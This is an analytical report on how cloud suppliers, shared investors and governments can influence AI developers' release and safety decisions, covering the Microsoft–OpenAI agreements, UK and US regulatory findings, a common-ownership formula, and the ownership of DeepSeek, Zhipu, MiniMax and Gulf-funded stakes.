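Microsoft and OpenAI weakened the AGI exception to Microsoft's rights when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. They announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.

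In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced another revision to their agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI must share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever technical progress it makes. It can sell its products on any cloud but normally has to launch them first on Microsoft's. A declaration of AGI would now matter much less to Microsoft, so forecasters can give it little weight. The launch-first term deserves more attention because it could affect the date of an ordinary release. The announcement did not settle whether Microsoft could use a model that OpenAI had finished but decided to withhold.

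### What regulators found when they could demand documents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after Altman's dismissal and return. It decided in March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) nevertheless concludes that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

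UK law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest is full legal control. A supplier that can stop a developer from working with a particular customer may have material influence, while one that can choose the developer's customers is closer to de facto control. The CMA looks at votes and at how the relationship works in practice, including supply contracts and dependence on funding.

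The CMA can treat a move from one level of control to a higher one as a new merger. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, and the time limit for reviewing that change had long passed, so the CMA only had to decide whether the influence had since become de facto control. It found that it had not, partly because Microsoft had reduced its control over OpenAI's computing supply in January 2025, during the investigation. The decision therefore shows only that Microsoft's influence had not reached the next legal level. The test also concerned OpenAI's behaviour in the market, so the CMA had no reason to ask whether Microsoft could shorten a safety test.

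The companies' own accounts of Microsoft's influence were unreliable. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024, OpenAI listed five "critical inputs" in which Microsoft had something, but the published decision omits what it had. Both companies also made an early statement about Microsoft's consent rights. The CMA then found "numerous instances" of something in their internal documents, but deleted the description from the published decision at their request. Readers can tell that the documents undermined the statement, but not what Microsoft could refuse.

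In November 2023, OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to his staff, and the CMA thinks he might not have returned to OpenAI without that support. But it also credits OpenAI's executives and employees, and calls Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft thus had its largest effect on OpenAI's governance by offering jobs, which outsiders could not have predicted from any contract or share register.

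The FTC's study covered more partnerships but gave less detail about each. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies to explain, among other things, how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases. Its staff found that cloud providers had access to some developers' financial results, customer numbers and model specifications. At least one provider had a right to advance notice of important decisions. One partnership gave the provider input on a subject that is redacted in the published report. The subject might be model launches or something harmless, such as joint advertising.

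The study also relies on information that the companies supplied only until September 2024, before most of the contracts described above. The FTC's staff combined or anonymised much of the evidence to protect trade secrets and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Even so, the two investigations show that secrecy can hide a good deal of influence from ordinary outside assessors. A regulator with legal powers found consent rights and pressure. OpenAI had at first denied that these amounted to material influence. An assessor without those powers would have had to infer the rights and pressure from press releases.

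### Do several suppliers leave a developer freer?

A supplier's threats are less effective against a developer that can move some of its work to other suppliers. Anthropic has announced large capacity deals with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX, and it offers its Claude models on the three largest clouds. Rolfes raised Anthropic's score for computing independence from 5 to 8 out of 10 after the SpaceX contract became public, even though SpaceX can end it at short notice. The CMA reasoned similarly when it gave weight to OpenAI's new suppliers.

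This argument is convincing about threats from a single company. It would be hard for Google to make Anthropic release a model early by threatening to withhold computers, because Anthropic could turn to Amazon and Google would lose a customer worth at least $121.3 billion. But switching providers takes time, and Amazon remains Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. Having more suppliers also doesn't remove the interest they share. They all earn more when people use more AI, so a developer that wanted to slow down for a year would be going against the financial interests of all its suppliers.

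Cloud providers and chip makers might not all press developers to release models quickly. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell Claude to their own customers, so a disastrous release would hurt them too. A cautious supplier could ask for more testing. An assessor who knows that a supplier has influence still has to guess whether it would push for speed or caution.

There is almost no record of cloud providers or chip makers influencing actual safety decisions. The CMA's published decision gives no example of Microsoft making OpenAI release, delay or restrict a model for safety reasons. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, but it said this in the same early submissions in which it denied that Microsoft had any material influence. Zinner stresses that the suppliers' contract rights are not evidence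 that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

In the closest known case, a supplier acted on its own. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024 and later confirmed it. Microsoft already had the model and could put it in front of users itself, without pressuring OpenAI to change its decision. Someone who judged everyone at OpenAI correctly would still have been wrong to predict that the company would keep GPT-4 from the public until the board approved it.

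An assessor of a particular release should first find out who else already has the model and is allowed to deploy it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's suppliers sell the developers' models through their own clouds, but a right to sell a finished product is narrower than Microsoft's licence to the underlying technology. An assessor can tell little about which of these rights a supplier has from the size of its stake.

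## What changes when the same investors own stakes in rival developers?

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, so shared owners could in theory weaken competition between developers and reduce the pressure to release models early. The effect depends on how much influence those owners have over managers, which outsiders can rarely measure. Economists disagree about whether shared owners change companies' behaviour in other industries, and there is no public evidence that a shared owner has changed an AI developer's safety decision.

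### Who owns parts of rival developers

Venture capital firms used to regard backing two direct competitors as a conflict of interest. By September 2026, at least 95 investors had stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook tally in *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They made up about two-fifths of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's, although some bought their shares from existing shareholders. Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, and Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were expected to join Anthropic's funding round in February, according to *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

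The table covers some of the main shared owners. "Disclosed" means an owner or developer has stated the fact in a filing or announcement, "reported" means it comes from a journalist, analyst or database, and "unknown" means nothing public confirms it or rules it out.

| Owner | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion promised (disclosed), worth about 2–6% (reported) | 14.6% (disclosed) | Unknown |
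| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 (disclosed), about 23% by March 2026 (reported) | About 1.3% in March 2026 (reported), plus shares bought at the listing (disclosed) | Unknown |
| Nvidia | $30 billion promised (disclosed), about 4% in total (reported) | About 2.6% in March 2026 (reported), plus $10 billion of shares at the listing (disclosed) | A stake (reported), size unknown |
| Google | A stake (reported once), size unknown | 13.4% (disclosed) | 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025 (disclosed) |
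| AMD | Unknown | $2.5 billion of shares at the listing (disclosed) | A stake (reported), size unknown |
| Sequoia and Altimeter | Stakes (reported), sizes unknown | Stakes (reported), sizes unknown | Unknown |

Amazon's interest in Anthropic is larger than its 14.6% stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that some of Amazon's loan notes did not become shares at the listing, and that converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%.

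The OpenAI percentages are less certain. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced how much Amazon and Nvidia would invest but not what share of the company they would get. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated the shares from OpenAI's valuation. Amazon would own 1.8% for the $15 billion it was investing up front, and 5.9% if it invested the full $50 billion. The remaining $35 billion depends on conditions that may include a stock market listing. The claim that Google owns part of OpenAI rests on one sentence in the Inquirer's article, which doesn't give the size of the stake, so the claim may be a mistake.

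Some developers also own stakes in their rivals or supply them. Google, which makes the Gemini models, owns a stake in Anthropic and supplies it, and SpaceX is also an Anthropic supplier. Google's 6.11% stake in SpaceX became public through a filing in Alaska, where companies must name holders of 5% or more (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026)). Vladislav Osipov of Oninvest reports that a Google executive has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. That seat probably gives Google more say at SpaceX than its larger, non-voting stake gives it at Anthropic.

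Commercial databases can miss investments too. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) uses one to list technology companies' investments up to December 2025. The list includes six model developers that Nvidia had backed but omits OpenAI, in which Nvidia invested in 2024.

Anthropic's listing will make some of the overlap easier to see. US institutions with more than $100 million in assets must report their holdings of publicly traded securities every quarter. These reports should start to include their Anthropic shares, but will not include their OpenAI shares while OpenAI remains private.

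### How a shared owner could change a manager's choice

Economists call this pattern common ownership. In the standard theory, each investor cares about the total value of its portfolio, and a company's managers try to please their investors in proportion to each one's influence. If some of developer A's influential owners also own part of developer B, A's managers will care somewhat about B's profit. The weight they give it, compared with their own, is

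λ = Σ(γ_A × β_B) ÷ Σ(γ_A × β_A)

Here γ_A is an owner's influence over A, β_A and β_B are its shares of A's and B's profits, and Σ sums the products over all of A's owners. If λ is 0, A's managers ignore B's profit. If it is 1, they value a dollar earned by B as much as a dollar earned by A, as if the two had merged. *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2020) writes the weight as κ and traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth's "coefficients of effective sympathy".

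In an invented example, founders own 20% of A and nothing of B, while a cloud provider owns 15% of A and 30% of B. The other owners of A have no influence. If influence is proportional to shares, the numerator is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 and the denominator is 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.0625, so λ is 0.72. If the cloud provider's shares carry no influence, only the founders' shares count, and λ is 0.

Suppose A's safety staff want three more months of testing. The delay would cost A $100 million in profit, and B would gain $80 million as customers switched. To A's managers, the delay effectively costs $100 million minus λ × $80 million.

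| Who has influence over A | λ | Effective cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 0 | $100 million |
| Founders, and the cloud provider at half its share | 0.44 | $65 million |
| Founders and the cloud provider, in line with their shares | 0.72 | $42 million |
| Founders, and the cloud provider at twice its share | 1.06 | $15 million |
| Everyone in line with their shares, with the other 65% acting as a bloc that owns none of B | 0.09 | $93 million |

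An outsider could know every percentage in this example and still not know which row applies. If the cloud provider's voting terms are unpublished, an assessor can't tell whether to predict muted or full rivalry. Even published terms might not settle this, because a supply contract can give the provider influence that its shares do not. The last row shows that the small owners matter too. If A's employees hold much of that 65% and act together, the cloud provider's interest in B barely affects the calculation.

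### Trying the formula on Anthropic

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders own 12.6% of its equity. That figure and the percentages in the table of shared owners are enough for a rough estimate of λ for Anthropic with respect to OpenAI. The estimate leaves out Google's uncertain stake in OpenAI, the shares that Microsoft and Nvidia bought at the listing, and smaller investors. If influence were proportional to shareholdings, λ would be about 0.23 once Amazon had invested its full $50 billion in OpenAI, and about 0.12 if Amazon stopped at $15 billion.

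But influence at Anthropic isn't proportional to share ownership. Zinner reports that the shares other suppliers bought at the listing carry no general vote, and neither do Amazon's and Google's stakes. If only the founders have influence, and they own none of OpenAI, λ is 0.

The formula does not work for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no claim on profits. If the Trust had all the influence, λ would be zero divided by zero. The theory assumes that managers answer to investors who want a return, and the Trust exists partly so that Anthropic's managers don't have to. The OpenAI Foundation does own shares, but it has no known stake in Anthropic, so its control also suggests a λ of 0 for OpenAI.

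An assessor who relies on voting rights should therefore treat the two companies as full rivals. The main reason to doubt this is the influence that suppliers get from their contracts. The smaller shared investors seem to have much less influence. When Sound Ventures, an early OpenAI investor, wanted to back Anthropic too, it first got permission from both chief executives, according to the Inquirer's unnamed source. An investor that needs permission to buy a stake probably can't dictate a release date.

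### Less racing or more growth?

Shared ownership could improve safety by easing the pressure to race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies invest less in responsible development when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. An investor with stakes in several developers gets part of the reward whichever of them wins, so it has less reason to object when one stops to test. It also has more to lose from an accident. In the invented example, if a disaster at A led governments to restrict B's models too, the founders would lose only on A, while the cloud provider would lose on both.

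However, shared ownership reduces the cost of delay only if customers switch to B. If they waited for A's new model instead, B would gain nothing and the delay would cost the full $100 million at any value of λ. Some launches also help rivals by persuading more businesses to use AI. If a launch earned A $100 million and B another $50 million, managers with a λ of 0.72 would value it at $136 million, and shared ownership would make them more eager to release.

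Shared owners should therefore tolerate a pause by one developer much more readily than a pause by all of them. A pause by all would hurt their whole portfolio and, if they also sell computers, their sales. But in September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said that none of them could slow down alone. If shared owners had much influence over them, slowing down alone should have been fairly easy. The leaders may have been making excuses, but their statement is some evidence that λ is low in practice.

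Sharing control might do more for safety than sharing profits. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that competitors would feel less pressure to race if several of them could jointly oversee one AI system. Non-voting shareholders have no part in such oversight. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company, police each other through it and set minimum safety standards. Each developer would then have a direct financial reason to object to another's recklessness, while an ordinary investor with stakes in several developers may not.

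Any such arrangement would have to comply with competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls for mechanisms that would let developers cooperate on safety without undermining competition policy, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what current law permits. A shared owner that privately arranged for two rivals to slow down could face the same legal problem, and would have good reason to keep the arrangement secret.

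### Does common ownership change behaviour at all?

Most of the evidence concerns prices. The best-known study, by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), found signs that common ownership had weakened competition between US airlines. Critics objected that the study's measure depended partly on the airlines' market shares. Competition itself helps determine those shares, so a link between the measure and ticket prices doesn't show that shared owners raised the prices. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2021) studied the airlines again with a measure that avoids this problem, and found that the overall effect of the "Big Three" fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was to lower prices.

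Results elsewhere are also mixed. Backus and colleagues cite a study of retail banking that found no strong direct link between common ownership and prices. They see more support for the theory in another study, which found that when a company joined a stock index, and so gained new shared owners, its rivals' share prices moved in ways that matched the theory's profit weights. That suggests investors expected some effect on competition, but it doesn't show that managers acted differently.

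Nobody knows how to measure an investor's influence, so every test of the theory has to assume a value for it. Researchers usually assume that influence follows shares. Even if they knew λ exactly, they could not calculate each owner's influence from it, because an industry may have thousands of investors and only a handful of companies. Backus and colleagues also warn that shares with unequal votes complicate investors' influence and sometimes remove it.

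The usual assumption has odd consequences when taken literally. *Common Ownership in America* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2019) measured profit weights among large American companies from 1980 to 2017. The weights rose, mainly because investors in general had diversified. By 2017 they implied that over 10% of S&P 500 companies were moving value to other companies at the expense of their own less diversified shareholders, as A's managers would want to do with a λ of 1.06. The paper calls such predictions "unrealistically strong". Real managers evidently pay less attention to their shareholders' other investments than the theory predicts.

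The airline results are a poor guide to AI developers. The funds in those studies hold small stakes in thousands of companies, so they have little reason to care about any one rivalry. Amazon has far more at stake in OpenAI and Anthropic and deals with both directly. But Amazon can't vote its Anthropic shares on general matters, while an index fund can vote its airline shares.

### Applying the theory to AI

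Work on common ownership in AI so far consists mostly of legal argument. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study of AI partnerships, argues that Nvidia has a financial reason to favour the developers it partly owns when chips are scarce, though she acknowledges there is no public evidence that it has done so. She also argues that SpaceX may avoid competing directly with Anthropic because its deal to supply Anthropic with computing is worth $45 billion. That incentive doesn't depend on SpaceX owning Anthropic shares, so an assessor who looked only for shared owners would miss it.

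Joint projects create similar links. Stargate, a data-centre venture, brings together OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip designer Arm and MGX, an investment group backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. A Yale expert argued that such cooperation between competitors violates antitrust law (Fortune, 2025).

Barnett does not share the regulators' worries. He thinks Microsoft backed OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection as a hedge, because it didn't know which would succeed. He also argues that OpenAI might never have been able to enter the market and challenge Google without a partner like Microsoft. This is a good argument that shared investors can increase competition, but it is less reassuring about safety. If these investors fund developers that could not otherwise have afforded to compete, they may add more developers to the race than they slow down.

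Regulators have mostly examined these links one at a time. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all fell outside merger law because no single deal gave one company control of another. Under the theory of common ownership, the influence of every shared owner adds up, so regulators could clear each deal and still miss the combined effect.

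So far there is little sign that shared ownership has weakened competition between developers. The OECD finds that developers stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months before others displace them. This doesn't rule out a small effect, since nobody can observe how fast the same companies would move without shared owners. But it gives forecasters good reason to assume that developers compete fully unless there is evidence that a particular shared owner can influence a particular decision.

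## How do governments influence developers they may not own?

Some governments own parts of AI developers, usually through investment funds or state-owned companies. But even a government that owns no shares in a company has powers that private investors lack, such as refusing it an export licence, holding up its stock market listing, or ordering it to stop serving some of its customers. In countries as different as China, the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates, a state shareholding is therefore a poor guide to whether the government will direct a developer's safety decisions.

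### Which links can outsiders see?

The table lists the main links between states and companies, roughly from the easiest to the hardest for an outsider to see.

| Link | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct shareholding | The US government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 | Most of the terms, if the company is listed |
| Sovereign-fund stake | Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in 2025 | That the fund invested, but rarely how much it owns |
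| Special share with extra rights | Chinese state entities own 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary | The stake, and sometimes the rights |
| Export controls | The US restricts sales of American technology to the Chinese developer Zhipu | The restriction, but few decisions on individual licences |
| Procurement | Chinese state-owned enterprises buy systems from Zhipu | Some contract values |
| Subsidies and computing access | The European Union gives start-ups time on public supercomputers | The programme, but not always who gets what |
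| Security-law duties | Chinese law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and some US surveillance orders forbid the recipient to disclose them | The law, but not the orders |
| Informal pressure | Officials urge a developer to use domestic chips | Only what leaks |

A government's less visible links to a company can be stronger than its more visible ones. The Intel deal gave the US government shares but no board seat, and mostly committed it to vote with the company's board. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. That sort of pressure probably gives a government more influence than shares it can't vote freely.

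### DeepSeek's new investors

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). DeepSeek took no outside funding until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion. Liang himself supplied a controlling share of that round, according to Dina (2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Jiang (2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*) concludes that the deal strengthened Liang's control.

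The terms were unusual in that all but one of the other investors had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes, and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The exception was China's national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan. These details come from 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

State investors supplied only 2% of that first round. The totals for both rounds imply that the first was worth about 50 billion yuan, so the national fund's 1 billion accounts for essentially all of the 2%. The fund was therefore the only state investor, and it was also the only investor that did not have to give up its votes. This looks like a deliberate privilege, but DeepSeek is a private company and has not had to publish what the fund got, which could be a handful of ordinary votes or a veto.

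DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors in a second round in October. State investors supplied about 27% of the money. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two investment banks, each of which put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

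The 27% figure is the state's share of the money in one round, not its share of DeepSeek. State investors supplied about 19% of the money across the two rounds, and they almost certainly own much less than 19% of the company, because Liang's side owned all of it before either round. Their share of the votes could be smaller still. If the October investors accepted the same terms as the June investors, the state telecoms companies and insurers have no votes. An assessor who took 27% of the round to mean 27% of the votes could overstate the state's voting power by nearly 27 percentage points.

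The US government also influences DeepSeek, through export controls that helped to make chips such as Nvidia's B300 scarce in China. While DeepSeek was raising the second round, the price there of a server with eight B300s rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. 智东西 gives this as one reason why DeepSeek doubled the size of the round, along with fear of an AI bubble. The controls may therefore have pushed DeepSeek towards larger investors, some of them owned by the Chinese state.

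### What Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders know much more about their owners.

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, is a mainland Chinese company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University. Its founders and two employee shareholding vehicles have agreed to vote together. After a share sale in July, their group held 28.6% of Zhipu, according to the company's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026).

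Before listing, Zhipu disclosed how much each investor had paid. Six investors appear from their names to be linked to public authorities in Beijing, Tianjin, Zhuhai and Shanghai's Pudong district. Together they invested 2.95 billion yuan between November 2024 and May 2025, more than nine times Zhipu's 2024 revenue. If none has sold shares, they own about 11% of the company.

That 11% is unlikely to vote as a bloc. Chinese cities compete for technology companies, and Zhuhai would presumably prefer Zhipu to expand in Zhuhai rather than Tianjin. The state's share of the 11% is also hard to determine. Most of the six are limited partnerships, in which one party manages the fund and others supply the money, and some of that money may be private. Conversely, another Zhipu investor holds money from China's national pension reserve but is managed by a venture capital firm, Legend Capital. Legend's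 president sits on Zhipu's board, and an assessor could reasonably classify that seat as either private or partly state.

State customers may matter more to Zhipu than state shareholders. The Edge Singapore reports that backing from local government funds and technology companies helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer customised systems to public cloud services. Zhipu also wants to list in Shanghai, which requires approval from the securities regulator and the exchange, as Knowledge Atlas Technology told its shareholders. This gives Zhipu a good reason to avoid annoying officials, whoever owns its shares.

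MiniMax's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement among Chinese technology companies with foreign investors. China limits foreign ownership of many internet services to 50%. To get around the limit, a company can have Chinese citizens own the business that needs the licence and sign contracts giving the offshore parent control of the business and its profits. Lawyers call that business a variable interest entity. Foreign shareholders own the parent, which holds contracts with the licensed business instead of shares in it. The contracts are useful only while Chinese courts and regulators tolerate them, which gives the state some influence over every company that relies on them.

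MiniMax ran its main Shanghai subsidiary this way until 2025, with its founder Yan Junjie and an employee as the registered owners. It then bought the subsidiary outright for 9.9 million yuan and ended the contracts. Two other companies now hold the internet licences for its Chinese apps. Yan owns 99% of their parent and the same employee owns 1%. Accounts of the structure from 2024 are therefore out of date, but MiniMax still depends on its founder for access to the licences.

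Yan's votes are easier to establish. According to the financial data site etnet, Yan held 25.2% of MiniMax's shares at the listing but 71.5% of its votes, because most of Yan's shares carry ten votes each. Yan's control wedge is therefore about 46 points, close to that of Anthropic's founders. But every share carries only one vote on "Reserved Matters", which under Hong Kong's rules include changes to the company's constitution and the removal of independent directors, so Yan has much less power over those decisions. Even published figures can be misleading. The same site lists Alibaba's stake as 17.06%, which is its percentage of the one-vote shares alone. Alibaba owned about 12.6% of the whole company and had 3.8% of the votes.

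Five state investors together owned about 2.1% of MiniMax's shares before its listing, with 0.6% of the votes. They were China Life, two funds run by a state-controlled investment bank, a fund linked to the state broadcaster and a Shanghai state fund.

| | DeepSeek | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Private company | Mainland company listed in Hong Kong | Cayman company listed in Hong Kong |
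| Founders' control | Liang controls it, but the exact votes are unpublished | A voting pact covers 28.6% of the shares | Yan has 71.5% of most votes |
| State money | About 19% of the money raised in two rounds | About 11% of the shares, if six local investors have kept theirs | At least 2.1% of the shares before the listing |
| Main unknown | What votes the state investors have | Who directs the local funds | What officials ask for when they renew a licence |

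A prospectus cannot show whether an official has telephoned the chief executive, or what a regulator has asked for in private. It may also contain little about safety. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion in July and planned to spend 55% of it, or HK$17.3 billion, on research. Knowledge Atlas Technology lists four aims for its models, including "rigorous safety governance" and getting AI to train AI. Zhipu gave no separate budget for either, so investors cannot tell how much of the research money will go to safety.

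### One per cent with a board seat

The Chinese state can also gain rights in a company by buying a tiny stake, typically 1%, that comes with a board seat or a veto. Such a stake is called a special management share, or golden share. In 2021 state entities bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state fund later took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

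These stakes are easy to miss because they are in subsidiaries. ByteDance's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and a list of its shareholders would not include the owners of the 1% stake in its subsidiary. An assessor has to look up who owns the company that holds the relevant licence. MiniMax's filings before its listing show no state ownership of its licence-holding company.

The power these shares give a government is also easy to exaggerate. China introduced them mainly to supervise news and online media, and a seat on one subsidiary's board does not give the government a vote on every product the group makes. The US government has a comparable golden share in US Steel, created in 2025 when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. It lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. Few people would infer from this that the US government decides how US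 Steel tests its products, and the same caution should apply to a 1% stake in China.

### Gulf money

Gulf sovereign funds have invested in several leading American developers. The companies and funds themselves announced most of the investments below, usually without giving percentage stakes, and some funds may have sold shares since.

| State investor | Developer and vehicle | Known votes |
|---|---|---|
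| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, directly | Percentages mostly unpublished |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, through a subsidiary that agreed to buy about $500 million of shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024 | None while FTX held the shares |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic and xAI, directly | Percentages mostly unpublished |
| Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia | xAI, through its AI company Humain, which invested $3 billion | A minority stake, which became SpaceX shares when the companies merged |
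| Saudi Aramco | Zhipu, through the venture fund Prosperity7 | About 1%, if unsold |

None of these stakes is likely to give a fund control. The Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors, and a fund with 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have only about 1% of the general vote. American prospectuses normally name only investors with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so most sovereign funds will not appear in them.

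In a staff memo that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company should accept Gulf money only as a financial investment, but conceded that the hope of further investment could give Gulf funds some "soft power". This seems right, and it implies that their influence depends on how badly a developer needs the next funding round. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it needs any one fund much less than it did in 2025. OpenAI is still raising money privately, so a fund of the same size may have more influence there.

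The US government also has influence over Gulf investors, because Gulf states want American chips and need its approval to buy them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, subject to security and reporting conditions. A Gulf fund that pressed an American developer to do something the US government disliked would put its own country's chip supply at risk.

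### Washington and Europe

The US government has used orders, contracts and agreements to influence developers. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its flagship models, according to a market news feed from Simply Wall St. Zhipu's shares jumped, and the company responded by announcing plans to release its next model, GLM-5.2, openly to developers worldwide. The US government made this safety decision without needing any shareholder votes, so nobody could have predicted it from Anthropic's share classes.

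Contracts give the US government less leverage than their size suggests. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic took in 84 times that in the third quarter of 2026. Losing the money would barely matter to Anthropic, although its dispute with the Department of War in 2026 showed that a government customer can do more than cancel an order.

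The most recent channel is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters names six companies that have since agreed to set up internal safety teams by the end of the year and to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta are controlled in very different ways but made the same promises, so ownership evidently did not decide who joined.

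A company has an obvious reason to keep a voluntary promise to a government that owns none of it, because the same government buys its products, controls its exports and can restrict its customers. Such an accord is probably as strong as the threat behind it. Outsiders know what the companies promised, but they have to guess what officials would do to one that broke its promise.

The clearest case of state ownership in Europe is Mistral, a French developer whose investors include the public investment bank Bpifrance. The French armed forces also use its models. But the European Union's AI Act applies to both Mistral and its American competitors, and it lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. When the EU asked developers to sign its code of practice in 2025, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, though Bpifrance has no known stake in the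 last three. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### From a stake to an instruction

State ownership changes a developer's safety decision only if the stake carries some real power, the state has a view on that decision, and it presses that view on a company that would otherwise have acted differently. People often overlook these conditions and infer that a developer with state shareholders will do what the state wants on safety. Analysts have struggled to agree on whether state ownership makes Chinese companies' earnings easier to forecast, and safety decisions are harder to predict from ownership because the prediction also depends on these conditions.

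There is good evidence that the Chinese state can affect when a model comes out. Public chatbots have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, and Zhipu's assistant was one of the first to do so, in 2023. This rule applies to companies with and without state investors. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed the model. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders at the time. Neither case shows that the state's influence came from owning shares.

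Companies under the same government behave differently on safety, so state links do not determine their safety practices. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. MiniMax joined later, but DeepSeek had not signed by late 2025. All three operated under the same Chinese laws, and Zhipu, which had the most state money of the three at that point, had signed first.

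Signing also did not guarantee that a developer would follow through. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a frontier safety policy, and neither Zhipu nor MiniMax is among them. Meanwhile, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, had published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, both signed in Seoul, but only G42 is on METR's list.

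This evidence covers only a handful of organisations, and publishing a policy is much easier than holding back a profitable model. The differences between developers may also persist only because governments haven't cared enough to remove them. Beijing has been strict about political content, and Chinese chatbots behave much more uniformly on it. It could presumably impose the same uniformity on dangerous capabilities. So the evidence suggests that state shareholders don't routinely direct safety decisions, but it doesn't rule out a government doing so in an emergency.

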